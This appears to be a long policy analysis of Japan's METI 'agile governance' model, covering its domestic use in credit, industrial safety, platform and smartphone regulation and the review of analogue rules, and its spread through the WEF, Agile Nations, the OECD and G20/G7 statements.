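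METI also thought the courts and mediation were too slow and expensive for most small disputes. It cited figures showing that the dispute resolution service of Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center received only 167 applications in 2016 and 177 in 2018. The ministry wanted to put the whole dispute resolution process online, including enforcement of the result. It also wanted an independent body to hear appeals against private enforcement, for example when a platform deletes someone's post, because companies do not always follow a fair procedure.

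These measures all help customers more than other people. METI counted pedestrians who cross in front of self-driving cars as stakeholders, but a pedestrian has no contract with the manufacturer and cannot switch to a competitor. People in this position can complain publicly, but they depend mainly on the state to set the safety goal and on liability law to make the company pay. Strict liability, if it really covered compensation, would help them more than access to customer ratings.

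METI counted on online reviews and bad publicity to discipline companies, but worried that false accusations would spread and that harsh criticism of early failures would hold back innovation. It called for society to tolerate failures. Such tolerance may encourage engineers to admit faults, but it also requires patience from the people those faults may injure.

### Known difficulties of goal-based rules

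METI proposed guidelines, ready-made compliance tools and model contracts for small firms that lack the expertise to show they have met a goal. It would also demand less of companies that pose smaller risks. These measures should reduce the cost of routine compliance, but companies would still face uncertainty about what a goal requires, because METI did not promise that following a non-binding guideline would protect them from enforcement. Official certification could provide some reassurance, but METI proposed it only for certain cases.

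Strict liability creates a separate problem for small firms because damages for a death, unlike a fine based on turnover, are not lower for a smaller company. A small manufacturer may therefore depend on affordable insurance to enter the market.

Regulators who know less than the companies they regulate could demand the source code. METI was sceptical, because officials would struggle to judge whether the code was lawful, and disclosure could endanger trade secrets and basic rights. Authorities cannot always easily detect manipulation, and METI gave the example of Google, which the European Commission found in 2017 had ranked its own shopping service above competitors in search results.

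METI wanted regulators, prosecutors and courts to build their own digital expertise and consult outside specialists when needed. Accident investigations would gradually narrow the knowledge gap between companies and the state. This is sensible, but the state would gain much of this knowledge only after someone had been hurt, and from the company under investigation. Prosecutors who offer leniency for full cooperation also have to be able to tell when a company is withholding something. METI's design would therefore need a state with more technical expertise, even though companies would do more of the monitoring.

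Established companies may also write standards that suit their own products. METI acknowledged that self-regulation creates conflicts of interest and lacks the democratic process behind a statute. To limit these problems, it relied on broad participation, regular review, competition law and companies' freedom to meet the goal in another way. That freedom is of limited use to a newcomer, because an established company can point to a standard based on its own technology, while a rival with a different design has to prove from scratch that it meets the goal.

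As a more direct safeguard, the study group discussed auditing both the organisation that develops a shared technical design and its procedures. An outsider could then find out who had taken part and how the organisation had dealt with objections. METI mentioned the idea only briefly, in a supplementary note. The quality of the drafting also has effects abroad, because METI wanted Japan to promote its ideas through international standards, and World Trade Organization members have agreed to align their domestic technical standards with international ones.

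## What happened when Japan applied the model outside AI

Japan's experience outside AI is a limited test of agile governance because several of the best-known cases predate the model. The gas-plant scheme and the credit card bill came before the first Governance Innovation report, and parliament passed a law on large online platforms in May 2020, two months before the report. METI worked on the laws and the reports in the same period, so they share ideas, but nobody designed these laws to follow the published cycle.

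METI also looked for examples afterwards, paying Mizuho Research & Technologies in the fiscal year to March 2022 to survey about eight "practice cases" of agile governance using existing documents. Such a survey can show that older schemes resemble the model, but not that the model produced their results.

The clearest example of a policy designed under the model is the government's review of rules that require paper, visits or human inspection. One of the review's guiding principles was called "agile governance". A 2022 law on industrial safety also came after the first two reports, but it mainly extended the approach of the gas-plant scheme.

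### Credit checks and industrial safety

Under the old Installment Sales Act, a card company had to estimate how much each customer could afford to repay in a year by subtracting living costs and instalments already due from the customer's income. It could not set a credit limit above 90% of that estimate. For a hypothetical customer who earns 3 million yen, needs 1.2 million to live on and owes 300,000 in instalments, the estimate is 1.5 million yen and the highest limit is 1.35 million, however reliably the customer has paid in the past.

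Since April 2021, a company has been able to use its own method, such as an analysis of purchases and payment records, if METI certifies it. Merpay, the payments arm of the online marketplace Mercari, received the first certificate in August 2021. METI examines the method in advance and receives reports on how often customers fall behind on payments. It can order improvements or withdraw the certificate.

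Credit suits the governance cycle unusually well. Missed payments are common, show up within months and are easy to count, so a lender soon learns whether its method works. But the default rate mainly measures the lender's losses and doesn't identify customers who keep up their payments by borrowing elsewhere or going without necessities. The old formula, though crude, set aside money for living costs.

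In industrial safety, the 2017 scheme had already freed qualifying gas plants from the yearly shutdown. The 2022 law, in force since December 2023, created a broader certificate for operators in high-pressure gas, city gas and electricity. To get one, a company must show that it uses advanced technology such as sensors, manages risk well and protects its systems against cyberattacks. Certified companies can carry out some inspections themselves and keep records of them, while other companies need an official inspection or have to file paperwork. METI grants the certificates and can inspect sites and withdraw certificates.

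METI's third report described the conditions of the 2017 scheme but gave no accident figures for the plants or default rates for the certified lenders. The plants' savings from fewer shutdowns are easy to measure, but their safety is harder to judge because serious accidents are too rare to reveal a change in risk quickly. Comparing them with other plants would also make the scheme look better than it is, since only well-run plants qualify.

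### Online platforms: yearly reports and reviews

Before 2021, a seller with a complaint about an online marketplace depended mostly on the Antimonopoly Act, Japan's general competition law, which the Japan Fair Trade Commission enforces case by case. In early 2020 the marketplace operator Rakuten planned to make its sellers offer free delivery on orders of 3,980 yen or more. The commission asked a court for an emergency order against the plan, then withdrew the request when Rakuten agreed not to impose the requirement on every seller at once. Such enforcement can stop a particular practice, but it does little for a seller whose account is removed without explanation.

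The Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms, which took effect in February 2021, deals with such everyday complaints. It covers only very large platforms, which at first meant online malls with yearly sales in Japan of at least 300 billion yen and app stores with at least 200 billion. METI designated Amazon, Rakuten and Yahoo Japan for their malls, and Apple and Google for their app stores. It added large digital advertising platforms in 2022.

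A designated company must disclose its terms to the businesses that use it, including the main factors that determine search rankings. It must give reasons when it refuses to deal with a seller, and advance notice when it changes its terms. It also needs fair procedures for handling complaints and disputes. METI's guidelines describe what these procedures should achieve, and the company decides how.

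Every year the company sends METI a report on its business and an assessment of its own performance. The minister reviews the report, listens to sellers, consumers and academics, and publishes the results. METI also set up advice desks, run by trade associations, where sellers and app developers can complain without confronting the platform themselves. A seller that depends on Amazon, for example, may be reluctant to criticise it openly.

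METI says companies are then "required to voluntarily work towards" more transparency and fairness. A company must make an effort, but the review does not require a particular result. METI presented the arrangement as two connected cycles, in which the company would improve its platform and the government would use what it learned to revise its ordinances and guidelines.

The penalties are small. A company that fails to disclose its terms receives a recommendation, then an order, and faces a fine of up to 1 million yen if it ignores the order. The act applies to online malls with yearly sales of at least 300 billion yen. For inadequate complaints procedures, METI can only make a recommendation and publish it. If METI suspects a breach of competition law, it can ask the Fair Trade Commission to act. METI's own reports had called for penalties large enough to threaten a company's survival,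 but the 2020 act adopted the model's reporting requirements without the sanctions meant to support them.

METI published its first review in December 2022. For the online malls, it covered changes to terms, suspended accounts, refunds and how the operators treated their own products. For the app stores, it also covered commissions, compulsory payment systems and app approval. The companies had made some improvements, but sellers and developers still wanted clearer reasons for suspensions and rejections. On commissions and the favouring of a platform's own products, METI mostly asked the companies to explain and justify their practices better.

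Better explanations help a seller suspended for a correctable mistake, but they are much less useful to a developer who already understands a 30% commission and objects to paying it. iPhone developers had no other app store, and Google's store dominated on Android phones even though Android allowed others. Apple and Google could therefore meet every disclosure duty without resolving the developers' main complaint.

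In 2021 Parliament passed a separate law for shoppers, the Act for the Protection of Consumers who use Digital Platforms. It created a council in which platform companies, consumer groups and government agencies discuss how platforms should protect buyers. The council gave consumer groups a formal place that METI's study group had not, but that place does not let them change a platform's terms.

### Why Japan added prohibitions for smartphones

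The push for stricter rules came from the Headquarters for Digital Market Competition, which the government set up within the Cabinet in 2019. According to METI, the headquarters' secretariat brought together officials from METI, the Fair Trade Commission and the communications ministry. In June 2023 the headquarters published its final report on smartphones, which found that competition cases took too long in such fast-moving markets and recommended banning certain practices in advance.

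Parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Competition for Specified Smartphone Software in June 2024. It covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, and the Fair Trade Commission designated Apple, its Japanese subsidiary iTunes and Google in March 2025. Among other things, these companies may not:

- block rival app stores
- stop developers from using other payment systems
- favour their own services in search results without good reason
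- use data they collect from other companies' apps to compete with those apps
- keep phone functions for their own apps and deny them to rivals

Some of the prohibitions have exceptions for security, privacy and child protection, but these apply only if the company could not achieve the same purpose in a less restrictive way.

A company that breaks the main prohibitions can face a surcharge of 20% of the relevant sales in Japan, or 30% for a repeat offence. A 20% surcharge on sales of 100 billion yen would be 20 billion yen, which is 20,000 times the largest fine under the 2020 act. When the prohibitions took full effect in December 2025, Apple opened iPhones in Japan to other app stores and payment methods, but still charged commission on many of the sales. Developers gained a choice they lacked under the system of reports and reviews, but whether they pay much less depends on those commissions.

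Under the 2024 act, Apple and Google must now open their systems, but they can still design their own ways of doing so. They report on their compliance every year and discuss problems with the commission, which also publishes guidelines.

The inner loop had failed for app stores. It could improve a company's explanations and procedures, but it could not make Apple or Google give up their lucrative control over payments and distribution, and further reporting was unlikely to change that.

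The outer loop eventually worked. The government replaced the goal of transparent terms with one of real choice and created penalties to enforce it. Because of those penalties, the 2024 act is closer to METI's full design than the 2020 act was.

But the yearly reviews did not start this change. The competition headquarters published its interim findings on smartphones in April 2022, eight months before METI's first review. Japan could also follow the European Union, which adopted similar prohibitions in its Digital Markets Act in 2022. The smartphone act took full effect nearly five years after the transparency act began. The episode supports METI's argument that goals need revising, but it is poor evidence that a cycle of company reports will get them revised, since a separate body with the authority to propose legislation had to do it.

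Japan has kept the lighter system for online malls and advertising. This is reasonable if most problems in those markets concern unclear terms and unfair procedures. But Japan's experience with app stores suggests that disclosure will not be enough when the platform profits from a practice that sellers object to.

### The review of analogue rules

In November 2021 the government set up the Digital Extraordinary Administrative Advisory Committee, chaired by the prime minister. The next month it adopted five "Digital Principles". Under one of them, agile governance, regulation should focus on the risk or performance that matters, make full use of data and stay open to continuous improvement. METI noted that this was narrower than its own model because it covered only regulation.

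The review targeted "analogue" rules, which assume that a person will look at something, visit a place or handle paper. In December 2022 Taro Kono, then digital minister, presented the review's count of these provisions in national laws and other official rules.

| What the provision required | Number |
|---|---|
| Inspection by eye | 2,927 |
| Floppy disks or other specified recording media | 2,095 |
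| A visit to an office to view documents | 1,446 |
| A person stationed on site or assigned full-time | 1,062 |
| Inspection at fixed intervals | 1,034 |
| Notices displayed on paper | 772 |
| Training in person | 217 |
| On-site audits | 74 |
| Other | 42 |
| **Total** | **9,669** |

The ministry responsible for each provision had to revise it by a set date, and the Digital Agency followed up. Many changes did not need an act of parliament. For example, officials planned to update the rule on inspecting river structures by eye by issuing or revising official notices. In June 2023, parliament passed a single law changing the rules on paper notices and recording media that needed legislation. The government had planned to finish the review in three years, by June 2025, but according to the Digital Agency's outline of the work (2024), it brought the deadline forward by a year.

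The ministries made most of the changes quickly. They had to revise 8,162 of the provisions and had finished 7,983 by the end of May 2025, according to the Digital Agency (2025). By the end of September, the agency counted 8,017 revised, or 98.2%. The remaining 145 were 15 months past the earlier deadline.

This is strong evidence against the METI study group's doubt that Japan could update its statutes fast enough. Speed was possible because many of the changes were simple. The Digital Agency explained that about 8,600 of the 9,669 provisions needed no technical testing before new technology could replace the old method, and it treated weightier safety rules separately. More than a fifth of the provisions specified recording media such as floppy disks, and removing those words takes far less judgement than changing a safety rule.

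The number of changed provisions also measures officials' work rather than benefits to the public, because a revised rule usually permits a new method without requiring anyone to use it. The Digital Agency (2026) reports that Kimitsu City, near Tokyo, reduced outsourcing costs and inspection time by using drones to inspect road bridges. It also reports that Minami-Soma in Fukushima used satellite data to check more accurately which crops farmers had planted. These gains are plausible, but the agency chose the examples and did not give the amounts saved or compare how many defects the old and new bridge inspections found.

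Local governments have made much less progress with their own ordinances. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported the Digital Agency's survey in *34% of Local Governments Have Begun Reviewing Analogue Rules* (2026). By the end of March 2026, 56 of Japan's 1,788 local governments had finished a full review and 559 had started one. Only 103 of those 559 had reached the stage of changing rules or practices. Another 908 had no definite plans.

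All 47 prefectures had begun, but 540 of the 926 towns and villages had no plans to. The agency considers the review especially important in places with shrinking populations, where fewer staff have to maintain the same services, but those places often have the fewest officials to carry it out. The national government set deadlines for its ministries, while the work is voluntary for local governments. The agency has offered local governments manuals, a search tool and briefings, and the share that had started or finished rose from 23% to 34% in a year.

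The review was mostly one very large clean-up, whereas a cycle would need to continue afterwards. The government does still check new bills against the Digital Principles, according to the Digital Agency's *Efforts to review analog regulations*. The agency stopped updating its dashboard on the national review on 28 September 2026. Less than a month later, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara asked ministries to re-examine the results because AI was developing rapidly. An updated rule that allows a camera might still assume that a person will look at the pictures.

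### The 2026 reforms

In June 2026, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, which advises the prime minister, proposed a wider change. The first signatory, the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai, had also belonged to METI's study group. In their *Opinion on Regulatory and Institutional Reform for the AI Era*, Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues (2026) called for rules based on performance, with as few prescribed methods as possible and quick, repeated revision. They said that reform should not simply loosen regulation, and that the government should create or strengthen rules where the risks required it.

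They described a deadlock that prevents the cycle from starting. A company needs to run trials to show that its product is safe, but the ministry will not allow trials until the company has shown that the product is safe. Japan's regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test a new business under official supervision, is meant to solve this. Yet approval of a company's plan takes about eight months on average from the first consultation, according to figures the minister in charge gave parliament. About half of the approved companies started business within roughly a year of their trial. Some complained that the application was complicated.

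Eight months is a long time in AI, where, as Ochiai and colleagues mentioned, Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model and suspended it within days. They also complained that large foreign companies were in effect launching services through general chatbots before it was clear whether those services complied with Japanese law. Companies that asked for a ruling first could wait years. This was one reason they wanted stronger enforcement, which they considered essential if companies were to have more freedom over methods. They thought Japan's enforcement in digital technology and AI might not be adequate by international standards.

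The opinion addressed whether a company that follows official guidelines can still be punished, a question METI had left open. It recommended that the government consider giving such companies some legal certainty, while acknowledging that suspending enforcement altogether might not be possible. It also recommended clearer rules on human supervision of AI agents and on the records companies should keep of what the agents do.

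The proposals are much more specific about obstacles than about new controls. The opinion lists eight areas where existing law may be an obstacle, including walking robots, medical AI, recruitment and legal services. It does not name any law that should become stricter or suggest the size of any penalty. It expresses the views of the seven members, and the council's own recommendations of the same day focused on changes the government could make soon.

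Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi accepted those recommendations and promised to make more use of sandboxes and to set deadlines in advance for considering changes to rules. METI's cycle had no fixed time for reconsidering a goal, a weakness that a deadline would address. Takaichi's main example was the walking robot, which companies could not easily test on a pavement. The government would clarify when they could get permission to use the road.

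The government also reorganised an existing council as the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, which first met on 22 October. Kihara, who chairs it, asked for reform principles and a plan to speed up the use of AI, both due by the end of the year. Stronger AI governance was among the subjects to be settled after the new year. Businesses had until 30 October to report rules that hindered them, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) wrote in *AI and Digital Reform Council Holds First Meeting*.

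On 24 November, an expert panel under the new council took up two problems harder than removing a floppy disk requirement: how much AI may do of the work reserved for licensed professionals, and who is responsible for contracts made by AI agents. *Who Is Responsible If AI Orders Over Budget?*, a Nihon Jiji Shimbun report (2026), said the panel would set out its basic approach by the end of the year. A rule that only a doctor or lawyer may do certain work can protect patients and clients, but it can also protect the profession's income. Officials have to decide what the rule is for before they can write a performance standard to replace it.

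The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began its next round on 27 November. Its subjects include self-driving taxis and the use of AI in the licensed professions. It expects to make recommendations around May 2027, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Regulatory Reform Council Starts Work in Five Groups* (2026). News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reported that Takaichi asked the council to prioritize measures that would help carry out the government's growth strategy. The government was also preparing to add penalties to its AI law, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

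The next review may be larger than the last. On 5 December, Michael Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government intended to examine more than 16,000 laws and other rules to accommodate AI. In the earlier review, officials could count a provision as finished once it no longer required a person to be present. If they use the same test in the new review, they will not distinguish pointless visits from human checks that prevent harm.

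## How the World Economic Forum, Agile Nations and the OECD carried the idea abroad

While Japanese ministries were revising domestic rules, METI was promoting agile governance to other governments. It worked mainly through the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting; Agile Nations, a network of seven governments; and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which writes non-binding policy standards for its mostly wealthy member countries. All three were developing similar ideas themselves, and METI borrowed from them as well as contributing, so similar wording in two documents does not show that Japan's model had spread.

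### What would count as export

Agile governance would clearly be an export if a foreign legislature or regulator cited METI's model and used it to write or enforce a rule. A later foreign rule that copied features peculiar to the Japanese design without citing it would also make a reasonable case. Goal-based rules, public consultation and regulatory sandboxes are too common to be evidence of Japanese influence.

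The two loops are a better marker because they seem to have a Japanese source. According to METI's *Minutes of the 14th Meeting* (2021), a member of the ministry's study group traced them to the DEOS Association, which works on keeping complex computer systems dependable as conditions change. The phrase "governance of governance" is also distinctive enough to serve as a marker.

In a signed column in METI's second report, Shinto Teramoto, a law professor at Kyushu University and a member of the group, compared the spread of new legal systems to that of new products. In a model that Frank Bass published in 1969, the number of new buyers rises, peaks and then declines. Teramoto wrote that legal systems often spread in much the same way, as more jurisdictions and organisations adopt them. The curve counts only adopters, so foreign officials' admiration for the Japanese reports would not count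 as spread.

### The World Economic Forum

The name "agile governance" almost certainly came to Japan from the World Economic Forum. In January 2018 the World Economic Forum (2018) announced a global initiative on agile governance, and on 24 April it published a white paper, *Agile Governance* (2018). The paper defined agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policy-making", a definition that three Forum staff, Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie, later quoted in a United Nations publication, *Changing Mindsets to Realize the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development*. METI's study group first met 16 months after the white paper came out.

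The Forum's technology policy centre in Tokyo was METI's closest link to the organisation, and people moved between the two. Chizuru Suga ran the centre until June 2021 and in July took charge of METI's information economy division, which organised the study group. Suga's successor at the centre, Yamamuro, had spent 15 years at METI. These moves made cooperation easy, but they also make the centre's enthusiasm weak evidence of interest outside Japan.

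The centre also brought foreign practice into Japan. In February 2022 Teruka Sumiya described the centre's agile governance project in a talk summarised in the Japan Deep Learning Association's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #6* (2022). The project's aims were close to METI's and included several feedback loops and more cooperation among the parties. The talk's main practical example was the UK government's digital marketplace, where public bodies order IT services from suppliers that have already accepted standard terms, so they do not have to hold a competition for each purchase. The centre had also used British case studies when it advised the Japanese government on buying AI.

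Sumiya listed several open problems, such as who should choose the evaluation criteria, how to divide responsibility and how to give companies a reason to take part. The centre was still asking these practical questions a year after METI had claimed to supply the practical detail missing from the Forum's white paper.

The Forum had meanwhile worked with the UK government on a toolkit for regulators, *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), which it published in December 2020. The toolkit covers seven techniques:

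- looking ahead for new technologies
- setting outcomes for companies
- allowing experiments
- monitoring with data
- using self-regulation and co-regulation
- coordinating regulators within a country
- cooperating across borders

METI had a part in this work. Hiroki Habuka was one of 29 named contributors, along with Sumiya and Keita Nishiyama, another member of the study group. METI was also one of the government bodies that helped test the underlying framework. The Forum named Japan, Finland and the United Kingdom as countries that had recently developed strategies for more agile regulation.

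But no chapter of the toolkit is about METI's cycle, and its bibliography includes seven papers that the UK business ministry published between 2018 and 2020. One of them compared goal-based with rule-based regulation more than a year before METI's study group existed. The toolkit also suggests that regulators may need less agility over time, because predictable rules may matter more than flexible ones when innovation slows. METI, by contrast, expected the cycles to continue indefinitely.

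The Forum said the toolkit was not a guide to good practice, because many of the techniques were too new to recommend with confidence. METI then cited the toolkit in its second report as an international effort to build on.

The ministry and the Forum held their most prominent joint event, a "Digital Transformation Summit" in Shibukawa, on 28 April 2023, during Japan's G7 presidency. The G7's digital ministers met in nearby Takasaki the next day. A task force of experts and company representatives from G7 countries recommended reforming governance in an agile and flexible way as technology and circumstances change. At the ministers' meeting, METI's minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, announced that Japan would hold discussions on governance in view of the proposal, according to METI's *"G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma" Held* (2023).

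METI had therefore helped organise the event whose advice its minister then took to the G7. This is a common way to prepare an international meeting, and the task force included people from other countries. But it is poor evidence that those countries had been looking for a Japanese model.

### Agile Nations

Agile Nations was METI's most direct opportunity to get other governments to use its work. Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed its charter on 25 November 2020, with METI signing for Japan. They announced it on 9 December at a panel that the Forum and the OECD organised. Facebook, IBM, Siemens and Volvo were among the companies that welcomed the agreement, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nations Sign First Agreement to Unlock Potential of Emerging Tech* (2020).

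In the Agile Nations Charter, the members promise to promote five practices at home: spotting new technologies early, consulting widely, putting outcomes ahead of process, letting companies test new products and stepping in when rules are not working. They also agree to cooperate with one another, for example by sharing evidence, developing compatible rules and coordinating enforcement. The aim is to make it easier for companies to sell innovations across the seven countries while protecting citizens and the environment.

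The Agile Nations charter is not legally binding, and the members acknowledge that other policy considerations will sometimes come first. Each government has to join at least one project but can stay out of the rest. The charter was to last two years.

In the charter, the members define "rules" to include "digital architecture" as well as regulations and standards, and that phrase may have come from Japan. METI had given architecture a central place in its first report four months earlier. The charter does not credit METI, but the ministry is the most likely source because such agreements did not usually treat software design as a kind of rule.

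Britain led the Agile Nations network, as METI acknowledged in its slides of April 2021. The British government later announced the first conference under the title *UK-led international summit sets new horizons for innovation*. But when Habuka reported to the study group in September 2021, the list of METI's related activities included the creation of Agile Nations.

The members took until October 2021 to agree on a programme of ten projects. The UK government's *Agile Nations* (2022) progress report lists each project's leaders and supporters.

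| Project | Leader | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating national standards bodies | Canada | Denmark, UK |
| Experimental approaches to regulation | Denmark | Canada, Italy, UAE, UK |
| Anticipating new technologies | UK | Canada, Denmark |
| Agile governance guidebook | Japan | UAE |
| Digital credentials | Canada | UK |
| Security of internet-connected products | UK | Canada, Singapore |
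| Screening air cargo | Canada | UK |
| Treated wastewater in agriculture | UAE | UK |
| Digital health devices | Singapore | Canada, UK |
| Legal technology | UK | Canada, UAE (Dubai) |

Britain took part in every project except Japan's. Japan neither supported nor observed any of the other nine, so METI had few chances to apply its model to a practical problem alongside another government.

The guidebook project was meant to explain agile governance as a whole and provide a theoretical background for the members' own initiatives. METI used its third report for this. It planned to ask the other members for comments in April 2022 and published the report that August. The network then had a Japanese account of agile governance, but governments could comment on the text, or support the project as the UAE did, without changing their own rules.

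All ten projects were still under way when the progress report came out in March 2022, and none had produced a common rule. Denmark, for instance, had surveyed the members' use of sandboxes, and Canada had held four workshops on digital credentials. The British government said setting up the network had taken the first half of its term as chair.

The formal Agile Nations programme appears to have lapsed, though officials may still be in touch informally. The network's two-year charter ended in November 2022. The UK government's *Agile Nations* page still lists the UAE as the current chair, "until April 2023". The Government of Canada's *Agile Nations* page, dated 21 October 2025, describes the network in the present tense and mentions a recent consultation on regulatory barriers, but the only work programme it lists is from 2021.

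### The OECD's recommendation

The OECD began this work before METI had published anything. In November 2019 its Regulatory Policy Committee, where officials from member countries discuss how to make and review regulations, received a note on rule-making in the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the Forum's term for the current wave of new technologies. Delegates asked for a set of principles and discussed a first draft in April 2021. Ministers adopted the result on 6 October 2021 as the *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021). The OECD's account of this process does not mention METI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Unpacking the OECD Recommendation on Agile Regulatory Governance* (2021) also attributes the text to the committee's delegates.

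Japan could still have influenced the OECD's work on the principles. In January 2020, the OECD held a conference on "governance innovation", METI's own slogan. More than 200 experts attended, according to METI. In *Agile Nations* (2020), the OECD mentioned the conference together with its work on the principles. Two OECD officials, including the head of its regulatory policy division, also contributed to the Forum's toolkit, as did Habuka.

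The OECD could have taken the word "agile" from METI, Agile Nations or the Forum. In December 2020 it described its project as principles on "effective and innovation-friendly rule-making", and by October 2021 the title included "agile". METI published its English draft on agile governance between those dates, in March 2021, but Agile Nations and the Forum's toolkit had already used the word by then.

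The OECD also adopted the toolkit's slogan. Its *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* tells governments to move from "regulate and forget" to "adapt and learn", almost the same words the Forum had used seven months earlier.

METI and the OECD agree on the general direction and differ in several details.

| Element | METI's model | OECD's recommendation and guidance |
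|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Government, companies and communities, through cycles of their own | Governments, after consulting others |
| What rules should state | Goals | Outcomes, with detailed rules where necessary |
| What to revise | Methods and goals | Rules and the indicators that measure success |
| Preparing for new technology | Each party analyses conditions and risks | Officials scan for new technologies and compare scenarios |
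| Voluntary codes | A main source of detail below binding goals | Acceptable under certain conditions, but not the default |
| Enforcement | Large fines, leniency for cooperation, strict liability | Checks in proportion to risk, credible sanctions, cross-border cooperation |

The greatest difference, in the first row, is that METI designed a system of governance for society as a whole, while the OECD advised governments on making and enforcing regulations. In METI's system, a company running delivery robots goes through the same steps as a ministry. The OECD wanted governments to assess a rule's effects more often, even if some assessments were less thorough, and to keep checking after the rule took effect. This resembles METI's cycle, but ministries had long used impact assessments and later reviews, and the OECD mainly wanted them to use these tools faster and together.

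The OECD and METI also define regulation differently. The OECD's definition includes laws, orders and the rules of private bodies to which a government has delegated power. It leaves out architecture, which METI considered very important, although the OECD's guidance covers digital tools for monitoring.

The OECD is more cautious than METI about voluntary rules. Its guidance says that they "should not become a default option", and that a government should have evidence for choosing them and explain the choice from the start. The interests of business and government must be sufficiently aligned, small companies must be able to compete fairly, officials need timely data on the results, and there should be credible sanctions for misconduct. METI also called for effective penalties, but put less emphasis on governments justifying a voluntary code before relying on it.

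Suppose a government wants drone companies to follow a voluntary safety code. Under the OECD's guidance, it should first ask whether the companies would lose money by following the code and whether it can get their accident data. If safety is expensive and the companies can withhold the data, the conditions for a voluntary code are not met. This test is more practical for officials than general advice to combine hard and soft law.

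Unlike METI, the OECD also set a deadline for reviewing its own text. The committee had to report on the recommendation's use and continued relevance within five years, by 6 October 2026.

The OECD's later work builds on its own earlier work. *Regulating for the future* starts from the 2021 recommendation, and in *Agile mechanisms for responsible technology development* the OECD develops a separate model, which compares the stages of innovation with the stages of policy-making.

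### The evidence METI offered

METI kept track of how foreigners responded to its reports. Habuka told the study group that the English draft of the second report had received about 11,000 page views in its first two weeks, and that there had been about 30 invitations to speak in Japan and abroad.

The ministry's slides also include compliments. A deputy director-general of the Danish Business Authority wrote that good ideas sometimes have to come from far away, and liked how METI had combined agile governance with digital issues. The chair of a Swedish government committee on technology and ethics called the report "great input" to Sweden's work. The Danish authority was already a member of Agile Nations, and another compliment came from someone who had worked on agile governance at the Forum. The comments came from serious readers and may have led to useful conversations, but METI did not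 report that Denmark or Sweden had changed a rule as a result.

According to METI, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation had called the first report the most comprehensive and sophisticated so far on governing a digital society. A different part of the OECD, however, drafted the recommendation. METI also said that many official documents from the OECD and the Forum had quoted its work, but the footnotes to the OECD's practical guidance cite only other OECD publications.

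METI's best evidence was its statement that Britain had written a document using the Japanese report's framework to analyse British regulation. If so, a foreign government had used METI's model for its own purposes, which goes well beyond sharing a vocabulary. METI gave neither the document's title nor its conclusions, so it is unclear whether the analysis affected any regulation.

Later signs of attention abroad are weaker. The OECD's policy database has listed the third report, *Agile Governance Update* (2025), since July 2025, but the entry was added by a national contact point, an official who submits their own country's policies. A Vietnamese website's repost of Habuka's interview with Governance Matters publicized the idea but is not evidence that anyone adopted it.

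None of this includes a foreign statute or regulation that cites METI's model or copies its two loops, so "exported" is too strong a word. METI helped develop a vocabulary that it shared with the Forum, the British government and the OECD, and it energetically promoted its own version. It may have influenced officials in ways that don't appear in published rules, but that is true of almost any widely read policy report.

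The reception in Japan was also mixed. Members of the study group reported in September 2021 that businesses found the second report hard to understand and wanted to know how the model would benefit them. Some readers had wrongly concluded that they had to choose between hard and soft law. One member expected organisations to advertise "agile governance" without practising it, much as some companies exaggerate their environmental record, and wanted criteria for identifying genuine adopters. Counting adopters abroad would also be difficult without such criteria.

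Members thought that Japan needed a clearer purpose for its work overseas. One asked how the country would benefit from spreading the group's ideas. Another answered that if Japan built its own legal system that addressed Europe's concerns about AI, it could justify taking a different path from the European Union, which was then preparing its AI law.

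## How agile language entered G20 and G7 statements, and what was left out

Japan chaired the G20 in 2019 and the G7 in 2023, and each time its ministers got some agile governance language into a joint statement. Such statements have no legal force, but they vary in how much they commit governments to do. Ministers may commit to a step, endorse a plan, or merely recognise that a subject is important.

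### The G20 statement of June 2019

The G20 brings together large economies with very different political systems, including China, Russia and the United States. Its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019, and Hiroshige Seko, then METI's minister, was one of three Japanese chairs. The part of their statement on the digital economy has four paragraphs under the heading "Governance Innovation", with "Agile and Flexible Policy Approaches" in the subtitle (G20, 2019).

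METI's study group first met 11 weeks later, so the ministers could not have adopted its model. They used "agile" loosely, alongside "flexible" and "holistic", and their only example was the regulatory sandbox. They did not mention goal-based law or a cycle of review.

Three of the four paragraphs begin with "We recognize". The ministers recognised that new technologies would benefit from policies that do more to enable innovation, that some countries had made their policies more agile, and that governance itself needed to be innovative. They said they would "strive for innovation-friendly policies" and "look to remove barriers to innovation". In the last paragraph they supported sharing good practices, partly through an online collection of digital policies that the G20 set up under Argentina's presidency, and noted the work of international organisations.

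Governments could have kept all of these promises without changing any rules after Tsukuba. The strongest wording, "we will strive", applied to policies that help innovation.

METI later organised its thinking around governance for, of and by innovation. The ministers wanted governance to be "not only innovation-friendly but also innovative itself", which corresponds to "for" and "by". Governance *of* innovation, meaning control of the risks, appears in the four paragraphs only as a brief reference to guiding technical innovation. The ministers did discuss the risks of AI, such as threats to privacy and security, but in a separate section that relied on AI principles they described as non-binding.

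They also said governance should become more innovative "while not losing legal certainty". That condition is difficult to meet under METI's model because goal-based rules make it harder for a company to know in advance what is forbidden, as METI admitted a year later.

### The Takasaki declaration of April 2023

The G7 is a smaller group of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. By the time the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023, METI had published its first three reports and had a complete model to offer.

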